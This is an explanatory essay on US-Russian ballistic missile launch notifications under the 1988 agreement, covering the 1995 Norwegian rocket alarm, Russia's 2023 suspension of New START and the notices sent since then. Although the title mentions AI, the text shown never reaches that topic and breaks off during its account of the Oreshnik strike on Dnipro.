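# Russia's missile launch notifications after the suspension of New START, and what they suggest for notifications about AI

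## What a missile launch notification says and why states send one

A missile launch notification is a message that one state sends to another before it fires a missile. It gives at least the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down. The United States and Russia must notify each other before they fire intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are launched from land, or submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). This duty comes from an agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 31 May 1988, and that Russia inherited. Both countries fire these missiles in peacetime. A White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) lists the reasons as testing, training and keeping the missiles reliable.

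For fifteen years the 1988 agreement operated alongside a much larger treaty, New START, which took effect on 5 February 2011. New START limited the two countries' strategic nuclear forces and let each check the other's numbers through inspections and data exchanges. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, meaning that it stopped carrying it out but did not withdraw. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without arms control between them for the first time since 1972, as *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues 2026) points out. *Mitigating Miscalculation* quotes the US State Department as saying that the 1988 agreement remains in force independently of New START, and reports Russia's claim that it has kept sending notifications. Because the notifications are confidential, both points rest on what governments say about their own conduct.

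### What a warning crew can tell in the first minutes

A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts along an arc to its target. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of the exhaust with infrared sensors, while ground radars detect the missile itself once it has climbed above their horizon. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs how American and Russian early-warning equipment worked in the 1990s. Each American satellite had a line of roughly 6,000 infrared pixels that swept across the image of the earth every ten seconds. A satellite watching a missile field could raise the alarm minutes after a launch, tens of minutes before a radar on the other side of the world could detect the missile.

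Soviet designers gave up a little of that time to avoid false alarms. Their satellites viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that a rising missile stood out against black space instead of sunlit cloud. At that angle, the sensors had to look through a long stretch of lower atmosphere, which hid the exhaust until the missile had climbed out of it. Forden and colleagues estimated that the exhaust became visible at 10 to 15 kilometers in one infrared wavelength and 30 to 40 in another, so the satellites missed about the first minute of flight.

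Neither sensor can show what the missile carries or why somebody fired it. A test missile has the same engines as an armed one and lifts off the same way. The number of missiles and their direction are better clues, but direction takes time to establish, and there is very little time. President Reagan said in a televised address in November 1982 that an intercontinental missile can cross half the globe in less than half an hour (Reagan Library, 1982). A submarine can fire from much closer. Forden and colleagues calculated that American missiles fired from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after Russian radars first detected them. David Hoffman of the Washington Post reported that a Russian president who wanted to retaliate before the warheads landed would have about eight minutes to decide (reprinted in the Congressional Record's *NATO Expansion*, 1998).

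A launch notification gives the crew something to compare the signal with. If the exhaust plume appears at the announced test range on an announced day, and the radar track heads towards the announced impact area, the crew already has an innocent explanation. If the plume appears somewhere else, or forty plumes appear, the notice doesn't account for the signal and the crew still has reason for alarm. The state that sends the notice gains as much as the state that receives it, because it does not want the other side to mistake its test for an attack.

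Launch notifications can prevent only false alarms that start with a real launch. On 9 November 1979, American missile crews received warning of a massive Soviet strike because somebody had loaded a training tape into a computer at the Cheyenne Mountain command center. No missile had been launched, so a notification could not have helped. According to Forden and colleagues, raw satellite data settled the matter by showing no launches.

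### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

The best-known alarm caused by an actual rocket happened even though a notice had gone out. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket, from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had launched 607 scientific rockets since 1962, but never one this big. It climbed to 1,453 kilometers, according to US European Command (EUCOM).

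Forden and colleagues explain how the rocket could be confused with an American Trident submarine missile. Its first two stages dropped away too low for Russian radars to detect. The third also burned out below the radar horizon, but momentum carried it into view, where it trailed the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then climbed at about the height and speed of a Trident on its second stage, and the rocket threw off its nosecone where a Trident would have. They think the radar computers were almost certainly programmed to issue an alarm when they detected this pattern.

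Even a single missile heading away from Russia could look threatening. The rocket's path crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow, and Russian planners had long worried about a missile that would explode at high altitude and blind their radars just before the main attack. According to Hoffman's sources, the radar operators knew that they could be reprimanded for a panicky false report, but also that the object, if hostile, could reach the submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula in five or six minutes. They reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination, and the general on duty passed the alert up. Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded the radar forces, said afterwards that civilian and nuclear missiles "look practically the same" early in flight.

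Accounts differ on how far up the alert went. President Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and a former CIA official, Peter Pry, called the episode the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Vladimir Dvorkin, who headed a Russian military research institute, saw no danger at all. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects many such verdicts, including a Kommersant journalist's suggestion that Yeltsin mentioned the briefcase to remind the West of Russia's power while his army was doing badly in Chechnya.

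Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has changed his view of how high the alarm went. In a 2000 article with Forden and Postol, he described Yeltsin as directly involved in assessing it. In 2005, in PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, he wrote that Russia had never officially disclosed the details but that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. In 2020 he told Russia Matters that it was highly unlikely to have reached Yeltsin, that somebody may well have staged the briefcase scene a day later, and that he would rate the danger at about 3 out of 10. His main reason was that Russian procedure does not provide for a launch in response to one missile, and that the standard course is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. Russia's satellites probably also helped, as Forden and colleagues argue that they showed the American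 land-based missiles still in their silos. The 1995 launch is therefore weak evidence that nuclear war was close, but much better evidence that trained crews can fail to recognize a harmless launch, and the argument for notices depends only on the second point.

Norway had given notice of the launch. On 21 December 1994 its foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo, including Russia's, to announce a launch on some day between 15 January and 10 February, depending on conditions. The letter named the rocket, gave the predicted impact area of each stage and asked the embassies to inform their national authorities. According to Hoffman's report in the Congressional Record, the letter got lost in the Russian bureaucracy and never reached the radar crews. Within days of the launch, Yury Fokin, head of a European department at the Russian foreign ministry, said that the announcement had gone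 on to the defense ministry twice, on 28 and 30 December, as The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice* reported. Fokin was clearing his own ministry of blame, so his account calls for some caution. But he gave dates and said Norway had followed all the usual procedures, and the defense ministry declined to comment. The Norwegian government was shocked by a Russian media report claiming that the military had shot a missile down, as the Oslo Nuclear Project recounts from Norwegian archives.

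If Fokin was right, the warning reached a ministry in Moscow but was lost somewhere between there and a radar station. The letter may instead have arrived where it should have, without anybody noticing how much larger this rocket was than the hundreds before it. Either way, the form of the notice made failure easy. It was sent by diplomatic post a month ahead and covered nearly four weeks, so even a radar officer who had read it would have had little idea whether to expect a launch on a given morning.

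The 1988 agreement did not apply to this launch, because Norway is not a party to it and a research rocket is neither an ICBM nor an SLBM. But the agreement's rules on when to send a notification, and through which channel, address most of what went wrong.

### The 1988 agreement, article by article

The agreement is short, with six articles. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* reproduces the text with an official history.

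Under Article I, the agreement's central provision, each party must notify the other, at least 24 hours in advance, of the planned date, launch area and impact area for "any launch of a strategic ballistic missile", which the article defines as an ICBM or an SLBM. Because the duty covers "any" launch, it includes flights that begin and end on the sender's own territory. The agreement does not specify the range at which a missile becomes intercontinental, but an earlier US-Soviet treaty, SALT II, set the threshold for land-based missiles at 5,500 kilometers (*1979 SALT II*, 1979). The duty does not cover shorter-range missiles or cruise missiles.

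Under Article II, a notice is valid for four days, counting from the launch date it gives. If the launch is cancelled or delayed within those four days, the sender does not have to send another notice. If the launch is delayed beyond that, the sender must send a new notice, because the old one has expired and Article I still applies.

Article III sets out how precise the notice must be. For a launch from land, the sender must give the launch area, and an unofficial comment in an annotated copy of the agreement suggests that the name of the test range would be enough. For a launch from a submarine, the sender may name a sea or a bay, or just a quadrant of an ocean, about a quarter of its area. The drafters evidently did not want a safety notice to reveal the positions of submarines, which survive by staying hidden. The sender must give coordinates for the impact area, either the corner points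 of a zone or the center and radius of a circle, but can decide how large the area is.

The remaining articles are administrative, though Article VI later proved important. Article IV provides for consultations and amendments by mutual agreement. Article V leaves obligations under other agreements unchanged. Under Article VI, the agreement took effect on signature, has no end date, and allows either party to withdraw on 12 months' written notice.

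A notice that meets these terms could look like the example below. All its values are invented, and so is the layout, because the two governments agree on the format between themselves.

> **From:** Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, Washington
> **To:** Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, Moscow
> **Sent:** 3 June, 14:00 UTC
> **Subject:** Planned launch of one ICBM, under the agreement of 31 May 1988
> **Planned launch date:** 5 June
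> **Launch area:** Coastal Test Range
> **Impact area:** circle of 60 kilometers' radius, centered on 10°30′ N, 165°15′ E

If bad weather delays this test to 7 June, the notice still covers it. If the delay runs to 12 June, Washington must send another notice by 11 June. If a submarine were firing the missile, the notice could give a launch area as vague as "North Pacific, eastern quadrant". The agreement does not require the sender to give the hour, the missile's type, its payload or the purpose of the flight. The receiving country's satellites and radars would give a military planner most of the information in the notice within an hour of the launch anyway.

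The agreement provides for no inspectors and no penalty. It hardly needs inspectors, because each side's early-warning system can detect an ICBM launch, and the government then knows whether it received notice first. Alberque and colleagues write that there have been "no reported disruptions" since 1988. "Reported" is the right qualifier, because no one else would learn of a missed notice until the receiving government chose to complain.

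The notifications are secret because everything sent between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers is confidential unless both sides agree otherwise. The centers are a pair of offices, one in Washington and one in Moscow, set up under a US-Soviet agreement of 15 September 1987. Friedersdorf (1988), the US representative to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, sent the conference the agreement's text in *Letter dated 8 March 1988 addressed to the President of the Conference*. The text describes a dedicated fax link over two satellite circuits, one American-led and one Soviet, each running at 4,800 bits per second, with encryption material on floppy disks. Each side writes in its own language, and staff from the two centers meet at least once a year. Either side may also send messages that no treaty requires, as a show of good will.

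Unlike the Norwegian letter, a message between the centers goes to an office that exists to receive it, in a form its staff know, and it covers four days instead of four weeks. The message still has to get from that office to the radar crews, and the 1988 agreement does not cover that step.

### How launch notices came to have an agreement of their own

The idea predates 1988, but the earlier versions all had gaps. The first came out of the arms talks of 1969 to 1972. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, usually known as the Accident Measures Agreement of 30 September 1971, requires each side to give advance notice of a planned missile launch if the missile will fly beyond its own territory in the direction of the other. It doesn't cover missiles that fly in other directions or stay within the launching country's territory.

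The same agreement also imposes a different kind of duty. Under Article 2, the parties must notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. Article 3 requires the same for unidentified objects detected by warning systems and for signs of interference with those systems, again where there is a risk of war. These urgent messages go primarily over the hotline between the two governments. The original list of notifications for the risk reduction centers included the launch notices required by the 1971 agreement but not the accident reports.

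A state that sends an advance notice is announcing something it has planned, so it knows the facts, chooses the timing and has nothing to be ashamed of. A state that reports an accident may have to do so within minutes, before its own officers understand what happened, to a rival that may draw the worst conclusion. It must also judge for itself whether the incident "could create a risk" of nuclear war, whereas whether a launch is about to take place is a plain question of fact. A government that would rather keep quiet can judge that the incident could not create such a risk. Evidence that states keep sending advance notices is therefore a poor guide to whether they would report accidents.

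A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea added public warnings to ships and aircraft about dangerous activity over the high seas, including missile tests. These warnings mark an area to avoid but need not identify the hazard. SALT II, signed in 1979, would also have required notice of multiple ICBM launches and of single launches that would leave national territory. The U.S. Department of State says the treaty did not cover submarine-launched missiles, while Alberque and colleagues say it did. The discrepancy had no practical effect because the treaty never came into force. President Carter withdrew it from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

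In his November 1982 address, Reagan proposed to close the remaining gaps by having the United States and the Soviet Union notify each other of all test launches of ICBMs, submarine missiles and land-based intermediate-range missiles. His stated aim was to remove "surprise and uncertainty" when missiles suddenly appeared on warning screens. Alberque and colleagues report that Soviet negotiators refused to take up such measures separately from a full arms treaty. The talks on that treaty, known as START, stopped at the end of 1983. When the talks resumed under Mikhail Gorbachev, both delegations wrote launch notices into the joint draft in very similar words. The 1988 text did not cover intermediate-range missiles.

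By the spring of 1988, START was still unfinished and Reagan was due in Moscow. *Arms Control and Disarmament Agreements*, an official American handbook, records that in mid-May Secretary of State George Shultz proposed to Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze that the notification clauses "become a separate agreement". According to the White House statement in the Reagan Library, the American negotiator handed over a draft, the Soviet side accepted the idea on 29 May and produced a nearly identical text, and Shultz and Shevardnadze signed the agreement two days later.

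According to the statement, the two sides split off this part because they already agreed on it and could have it at once. The split made it possible for launch notifications to survive the collapse of arms control decades later, though nothing in the statement suggests that anyone was preparing for that. START, signed in 1991, also required launch notifications, with extra technical detail, but that requirement ended with the treaty in December 2009. The 1988 agreement was signed separately and had no expiry date, and its preamble cites the agreements of 1971, 1972 and 1987, none of which limits the number of weapons.

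## What Russia stopped and what it kept in 2023

President Vladimir Putin suspended New START on 21 February 2023, and on the same day his foreign ministry promised that Russia would keep sending launch notifications under the 1988 agreement. Over the next four months, Russia and the United States ended almost every exchange of information that New START required. Some had already lapsed.

### The treaty before the suspension

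Inspections stopped first, in March 2020, when the two countries agreed to pause them at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Talks about resuming them began in mid-2021 but made no progress, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. In June 2022 the United States declined to renew the pause, and in August it gave notice of an inspection. Russia responded by exempting all its facilities under a clause in the treaty's protocol that permits temporary exemptions. It argued that American visa and travel restrictions kept Russian inspectors out of the United States, so only the United States would be able to inspect. American officials replied that the clause was for specific conditions at specific facilities, and that Russia had named none. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a survey in the American Journal of International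 Law, describes this dispute.

The Bilateral Consultative Commission, in which the two governments dealt with questions about carrying out the treaty, also stopped meeting. The treaty required at least two sessions a year. Russia called off a session in November 2022, four days before it was due to start, and would not agree to another date. In January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was violating the treaty's terms on both inspections and the commission. The Russian Foreign Ministry rejected the finding on 8 February and declared its "unwavering commitment to New START", but Putin suspended the treaty on 21 February.

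### The announcement and the end of the data exchange

Putin announced the suspension in his annual address to parliament. He stressed that Russia was not withdrawing from the treaty, and he linked the decision to Ukrainian attempts to strike Russian air bases, in which he said NATO was complicit. "And now they want to come and inspect our bases?" he asked (CNN, 2023).

The Russian Foreign Ministry published a longer statement that day, most of it a list of complaints. Near the end, the ministry promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits until the treaty expired and to "continue to exchange notifications of ICBM and SLBM launches" under the 1988 agreement. The stated aim was to maintain "predictability and stability in the nuclear missile area". Launch notifications were therefore exempt from the start, and the United States did not have to bargain for them afterwards.

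Both houses of the Russian parliament approved the suspension law on 22 February. Putin signed it on 28 February and it took effect that day, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a specialist website. The law allows only the president to decide to return to the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension*. Russia also notified the United States of the suspension on 28 February and stopped sending the notifications that New START required, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). In remarks published the next day by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that Russia would not lift the suspension until the United States showed it was ready to abandon its "hostile policy", chiefly over Ukraine.

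The next exchange of data was due on 30 March. American officials said they had offered to keep providing their data but that Moscow had refused to share its own, according to AP's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War-era deal* (2023). On 28 March the White House announced that the United States would withhold its data too. The same day, according to the Arms Control Association, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called Russia's compliance with the numerical limits "nothing more than a gesture of goodwill".

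### Ryabkov's statements of 29 and 30 March

On 30 March Ryabkov said that Russia would keep notifying the United States of ICBM and SLBM launches under the 1988 agreement. The day before, he had said that Russia had suspended "all forms of notifications" and "all types of work under the treaty". AP reported that this suspension included warnings of missile tests.

AP described Ryabkov's correction in two ways. In the version that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reprinted in its newsletter as *Russia to Keep Missile Test Notices Under Cold War-era Deal* (2023), he "reversed" what he had said the day before. In another version, he "clarified" it. A reversal would mean that Russia had briefly decided to stop warning the United States about its tests.

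Ryabkov's words fit the milder description better. He was talking about work "under the treaty", and New START had its own launch notification clause. Russia could stop sending notices under that clause and still send them under the 1988 agreement, as the foreign ministry had promised five weeks earlier. But anyone who heard only his first statement had good reason to think that all the notices would stop. A few days before, Putin had announced that he would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and on the day of the statement the Russian military was deploying mobile missile launchers in Siberia. The episode shows how little outsiders can know about confidential notices. For a day, the only public evidence of whether Russia would keep sending them was reporters' interpretation of one official's remarks.

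### Russia's grievances and the American reply

Russia's main complaint was about the war in Ukraine. The foreign ministry accused the United States of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat". It pointed out that New START's preamble committed the parties to mutual trust and to "indivisible security", the idea that no state should make itself safer at another's expense. American policy, it argued, had destroyed this basis for the treaty. It also accused Washington of helping Ukraine attack bases covered by the treaty and then demanding to inspect them.

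*Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) sets out Russia's other, older grievances with the American answer to each. To get within the treaty's limits, the United States had converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and had stopped counting them. Russia said it could not confirm the conversions. (The two figures total 97, slightly fewer than the "over 100" in the ministry's statement.) The State Department replied that it had held exhibitions of the converted launchers and bombers, and that Russia could examine them as the treaty allowed. On travel, American officials said Russian inspectors had the visas they needed and could fly in on their own aircraft or on commercial flights. Russia also objected to American missile defenses, and Putin wanted any future talks to take account of British and French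 nuclear weapons.

The older grievances can't explain why Russia acted in February 2023, because Russia already had them when it agreed to extend the treaty in 2021. It had complained about the conversions for years and had stated its position on missile defense when the treaty was signed. The change since the extension was the war in Ukraine. Andrey Baklitskiy, an arms control researcher whom Bugos quotes, called the suspension "a political decision" that followed from bad relations. Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought that Russia had probably tried, and failed, to use the treaty to pressure the United States to stop supporting Ukraine.

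The foreign ministry also defended the suspension on legal grounds. It accused the United States of a "material breach", meaning a violation serious enough to defeat the treaty's purpose, and said that the hostility amounted to a "fundamental change of circumstances" since the treaty's signing. Both are possible grounds for suspending a treaty under international law, though the standard for changed circumstances is very high. The United States told Russia in a diplomatic note on 14 March that the suspension was "legally invalid", and said so publicly the next day. It maintained that it had not breached the treaty, that Russia was therefore still bound by it, and that each failure to send required data was a further violation.

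Bugos notes that New START has no provision for suspension, but a state can still suspend a treaty in response to the other side's material breach. The legal question is whether the United States had committed one, and the conversions were Russia's most concrete evidence. The treaty's consultative commission would have been the natural place to argue about them. The United States proposed an emergency session in March 2023, but Russia turned it down.

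The American position that New START was still in force meant that the United States was also bound by it and needed a legal reason to withhold its own data. American officials relied on the doctrine of countermeasures, under which a wronged state may temporarily stop performing some of its own obligations to bring the offender back into compliance. The response has to be proportionate and reversible. A senior official said that this entitled the United States to act "without actually suspending the treaty ourselves".

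### The American countermeasures of June 2023

The United States kept sending notices about the movement and status of its weapons for three months after Russia stopped sending its own. On 15 May, the United States also published its total numbers of warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers, though these were only a small part of the data it had withheld from Russia in March.

The one-way notices ended on 1 June. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four measures:

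- The United States had been withholding its twice-yearly data since 30 March.
- From 1 June it also withheld the notifications that New START required, including updates on the status and location of missiles and launchers.
- It revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew, refused pending applications, and cancelled the standing clearances for their aircraft.
- It would not provide telemetry from its missile tests.

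The department gave Russia advance notice of these steps and offered to reverse them if Russia returned to compliance. Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, said on 2 June that the steps would ensure that Russia "does not receive benefits from a treaty they refuse to abide by". An official told reporters the same day that the two governments had been in contact the week before but Moscow had refused to change course, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*.

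The State Department said that the United States was still notifying Russia of missile launches under the 1988 agreement and of large exercises under the 1989 Agreement on Reciprocal Notification of Major Strategic Exercises. The department did not complain in the fact sheet about Russia's own launch notices. This is some evidence that Russia had been sending them, because the department was listing Russian violations and had good reason to mention a missed notice. It is not proof, because the department was writing about New START and a government may keep such a complaint private.

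Ryabkov replied on 3 June. China Daily (2023) quotes him as saying that Russia had "taken note" of the American intention, "at least in words", to keep fulfilling the 1988 agreement. He said Russia would send no notifications under New START but would maintain the procedures of the 1988 agreement. He said this would preserve some transparency and predictability and help to avoid "further dangerous escalations". He also called the decision to suspend New START "unshakable".

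### What the treaty's disclosures revealed

The treaty's database recorded the number, types and locations of each side's weapons. Notifications kept it up to date, and inspectors visited bases to check it, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) describes. Suppose that Russia's March database listed a missile, identified by its serial number, at a particular base, and that the missile went into storage in May. A notification would report the move. American inspectors visiting the base in June would expect to find that missile gone and all the others in place. If they found something else, Russia would have to explain it.

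**Data exchanges.** Every March and September, each side had to give the other a database that included its total deployed warheads, the totals on ICBMs and on SLBMs, and the number of missile warheads at each ICBM and submarine base. Satellites can count silos and submarines fairly well but can't show how many warheads a missile carries, so each side most wanted the other's warhead numbers. The last Russian figures, for 1 September 2022, were 1,549 warheads on 540 deployed missiles and bombers, against treaty limits of 1,550 and 700. The United States declared 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers for 1 March 2023.

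Compiling the data took little effort, because a government already knows where its nuclear weapons are. But by sending the data, a government showed its main rival how its own warheads were spread across its bases. Most of the benefit went to the receiver, which could plan its forces around declared numbers instead of estimates. The sender benefited mainly from the data it got in return.

**Movement and status notifications.** Article VII of the treaty required each side to report changes as they happened, and Part Four of the protocol listed the notices. The U.S. Department of Defense has published the standard forms. A notice of a change in data gave the type of weapon, its location with coordinates, the name of the submarine, if any, the weapons' serial numbers, the new total and the date. By 1 February 2023, the two countries had exchanged 25,449 notifications under the treaty, according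 to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*. That is about six a day over twelve years for both countries combined.

Thousands of notices together let each side track the other's individual missiles, though a single notice was almost useless. The notices also offered clues about warheads. If Russia reported that a missile had left its launcher for a storage facility, or that a submarine had unloaded its missiles before long-term maintenance, American analysts could infer that the number of deployed warheads had fallen. The State Department said the main purpose of most notifications was to help each side verify the other's compliance, especially in combination with inspections. The receiver got nearly all the benefit of each notice, which took the sender a few minutes' work and revealed a small secret.

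Under New START, each country could carry out 18 on-site inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two, at sites with only non-deployed ones. START had allowed 28 a year, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that a Type One inspection did work that had taken two inspections under START.

At the start of a Type One inspection of a missile base, the hosts declared how many reentry vehicles each deployed missile there was carrying. A reentry vehicle is the cone that protects a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere, and the treaty counted each one as a warhead. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts had to let them count the reentry vehicles on it. Ten inspections a year covered at most ten missiles, a small sample of either country's force. But the hosts had to declare a figure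 for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would choose, so any false figure risked discovery.

Both countries evidently valued the right to inspect, because they used nearly all of it. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections in total. Together they were allowed 36 a year, or 324 in the nine full years before inspections were paused.

Inspections burdened the host more than any other disclosure. Foreign officers entered working nuclear bases, and the inspection annex, which NTI has published, even has rules on which types of aircraft could bring them. The burden grew in wartime because Russia would have had to admit American officers to bases that Ukraine was trying to strike with what Moscow saw as American help. The inspecting side gained most from a visit, though an honest host could also use it to show that its declarations were true. By 2023 Russia was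 giving up little by ending its own inspections in the United States, because it had not announced one since 25 February 2020.

Telemetry is the set of measurements that a missile transmits or records about its own performance during a test flight. Under Article IX, the two countries exchanged telemetry for equal numbers of launches, up to five a year. The data covered the flight from the ignition of the first engine until roughly when the last stage released its payload section. Foreign engineers can use such data to work out how a missile performs, so telemetry came closer than the other disclosures to giving away a design. In return, the country that shared it gained only the right to equivalent data.

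The exchange of telemetry required a new agreement every year, so it could stop without either side cancelling it. The consultative commission had to decide how many of the previous year's launches to include, and it could not do so once Russia refused to meet. The State Department said in June 2023 that it would not hand over telemetry unilaterally and that the treaty did not require it to.

Russia would still notify the United States in advance of when and where a test missile would fly, but it would no longer share telemetry, the data from the flight on how the missile had performed.

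The table below compares these disclosures with the notices that both countries kept. The entries on cost and benefit are judgements based on what each disclosure involved.

| Disclosure | Cost to the sender | Who benefits | Legal basis | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | High: foreign officers inside nuclear bases, with flights and visas to arrange | Mainly the inspecting side, which can check declared warhead numbers; an honest host gains some credibility | New START, Article XI; protocol, Part Five | Paused in March 2020; Russia refused to resume in August 2022; the United States revoked visas in June 2023 |
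| Data exchange | Little work, but reveals warhead numbers base by base | Mainly the receiver, which gets a baseline for its estimates | New START protocol, Parts Two and Four | Both countries withheld the data due in March 2023 |
| Movement and status notifications | Very little per notice | Mainly the receiver, which can follow individual missiles | New START, Article VII; protocol, Part Four | Russia stopped on 28 February 2023, the United States on 1 June |
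| Telemetry | Moderate to high: reveals how missiles perform | Mainly the receiver | New START, Article IX; protocol, Part Seven | Lapsed when Russia would not meet to agree on the number of launches |
| Launch notifications | Very little: a date and two areas | Both: the sender's test is less likely to look like an attack, and the receiver avoids a false alarm | 1988 agreement | Both governments said that they would continue |
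| Notices of major strategic exercises | Very little | Both, for the same reason | 1989 agreement | The United States said that it was continuing; Bugos lists Russia as continuing too |

### Two facts that complicate the pattern

Russia stopped sending movement and status notifications on the first day of the suspension, although these were short messages on a standard form and took hardly more effort to send than the launch notifications it kept. Being easy to send was evidently not enough to save a notification that mostly helped the other side. The United States sent its own movement and status notifications for another three months, then stopped on the grounds that Russia should not enjoy the benefits of a treaty it was refusing to carry out.

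The legal basis differed too, since the movement notices belonged to New START and the launch notices had their own agreement. The events of 2023 can't show which difference mattered more, because the notices Russia kept directly benefited the sender and also had a separate agreement. But negotiators had been treating launch notices differently for decades. Under START, a country could suspend its other notifications during an "operational dispersal", when it moved its nuclear forces out of their bases to make them harder to destroy. According to an analysis of START on the Federation of American Scientists website, launch notifications under the 1988 agreement had to continue even then. The drafters had foreseen a crisis in which a government would want to hide its missiles but would still need to tell others that a launch was only a test.

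Russia's decision to keep the numerical limits also shows that preventing false alarms was at most part of what it wanted to preserve. Keeping to the limits doesn't stop anyone from mistaking a test for an attack. Russia also claimed to have no legal duty to observe them during the suspension, which is why Lavrov could call its compliance a gesture of goodwill. The foreign ministry nevertheless promised to keep to the limits when it promised to continue launch notifications, and gave the same reason for both.

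Money may also have been part of the reason. *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, argues that an arms race would hurt Russia more than the United States, because Russia's economy was much weaker and the war and sanctions had weakened it further. If so, Russia may have promised only what it meant to do anyway, and a skeptic could say the same of launch notifications.

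The United States can check Russia's launch notifications much more easily than its promise to stay within the warhead limit, because American satellites detect launches. After the data exchanges and inspections ended, the United States had no reliable way to count Russian warheads, and Russia's last declaration was only one warhead below the limit. In its January 2025 report, the U.S. State Department said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024. It had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits, but thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year.

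### Whether the 1988 agreement covers every test

AP reported that on 30 March 2023 Ryabkov "wouldn't say" whether the 1988 agreement covered every missile test that Russia had to announce under New START. If it did not, Russia could keep its promise and still test some missiles without warning.

Any gap is probably small, because the 1988 agreement applies to every ICBM and SLBM launch, and those were also the ballistic missiles that New START limited. But the 1988 agreement sets no minimum range for an ICBM, so the two governments might disagree about whether a new or unusual missile counts as one. New START, like START, may also have required more detail about each launch than the date and two areas that the 1988 agreement requires. If so, Russia would still be announcing every test but telling the United States less about it.

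Bugos reported that Russia tested what its defense ministry called an "advanced" ICBM from the Kapustin Yar range in April 2023, and that the United States tested a Minuteman III from California about a week later. If Russia had decided that the 1988 agreement did not cover its test, the public would have learned of that decision only if the United States had complained.

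## The record of notified launches since 2023

Alberque and colleagues, writing in May 2026, knew of no accusation by the United States or Russia that the other had fired a long-range missile without notice, and they inferred that both were still complying with the 1988 agreement. Other public evidence about launches covered by the agreement is scarce and consists mostly of each government's statements about its own notices. The best-documented notice since 2023 came just before a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. The American and Russian governments both confirmed it, but the missile, a new type called Oreshnik, was outside the agreement.

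In 2023 Russia first promised to send launch notices and later said that it was sending them. Alberque and colleagues cite a report of 16 October 2023 by TASS, a Russian state news agency, in which the foreign ministry said that Russia was still notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches. This claim is hard for outsiders to check because it describes a general practice rather than a particular launch.

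The table lists individual launches where possible. It leaves out later Oreshnik strikes and the yearly nuclear exercises in which Russia fires ICBMs and SLBMs. "None reported" means only that public accounts of the launch do not mention a notice.

| Date | Launch | Notice | Who said so | Covered by the 1988 agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Russia: "advanced" ICBM from Kapustin Yar | None reported | No one | Yes, if it was an ICBM, as the Russian defense ministry said |
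| April 2023 | United States: Minuteman III from California | None reported for this launch | Washington said in June 2023 that it was still sending notices | Yes |
| 2024 | United States: ICBM and SLBM launches in general | Yes | Washington, in April 2025 | Yes |
| 21 November 2024 | Russia: Oreshnik, fired at Dnipro | Yes, shortly before launch | Both governments | No, because of its range |
| 12 May 2026 | Russia: Sarmat, a heavy ICBM | Yes | The Kremlin | Yes |
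| Mid-May 2026 | Russia: Yars ICBM from Plesetsk, reportedly fired during exercises | None reported for this launch | The Kremlin said on 13 May that Russia gives notice of all such launches | Yes |
| 28 August 2026 | Russia: unnamed mobile ICBM from Plesetsk | None reported for this launch | The foreign ministry had said six days earlier that Russia sends the United States such notices | Yes |
| Autumn 2026 | Russia: possible Sarmat test, unconfirmed | None reported | No one | Yes, if it took place |

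### The Oreshnik strike on Dnipro

Russia fired the Oreshnik at Dnipro on the morning of 21 November 2024. President Putin said it carried a non-nuclear warhead and targeted a defense plant in response to attacks on Russian territory with Western weapons. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said Moscow had sent Washington an "automatic notification" 30 minutes before the launch, according to Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro* (2024). An unnamed American official told Reuters that the warning had come through "nuclear risk reduction channels". Pentagon spokesperson Sabrina Singh confirmed this on the record and said the warning came "briefly before the launch", as Interfax's *U.S. pre-notified by Russia of Oreshnik missile launch* reported. These American statements did not confirm the 30-minute figure. The missile's flight to Dnipro would have added only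 minutes to the warning.

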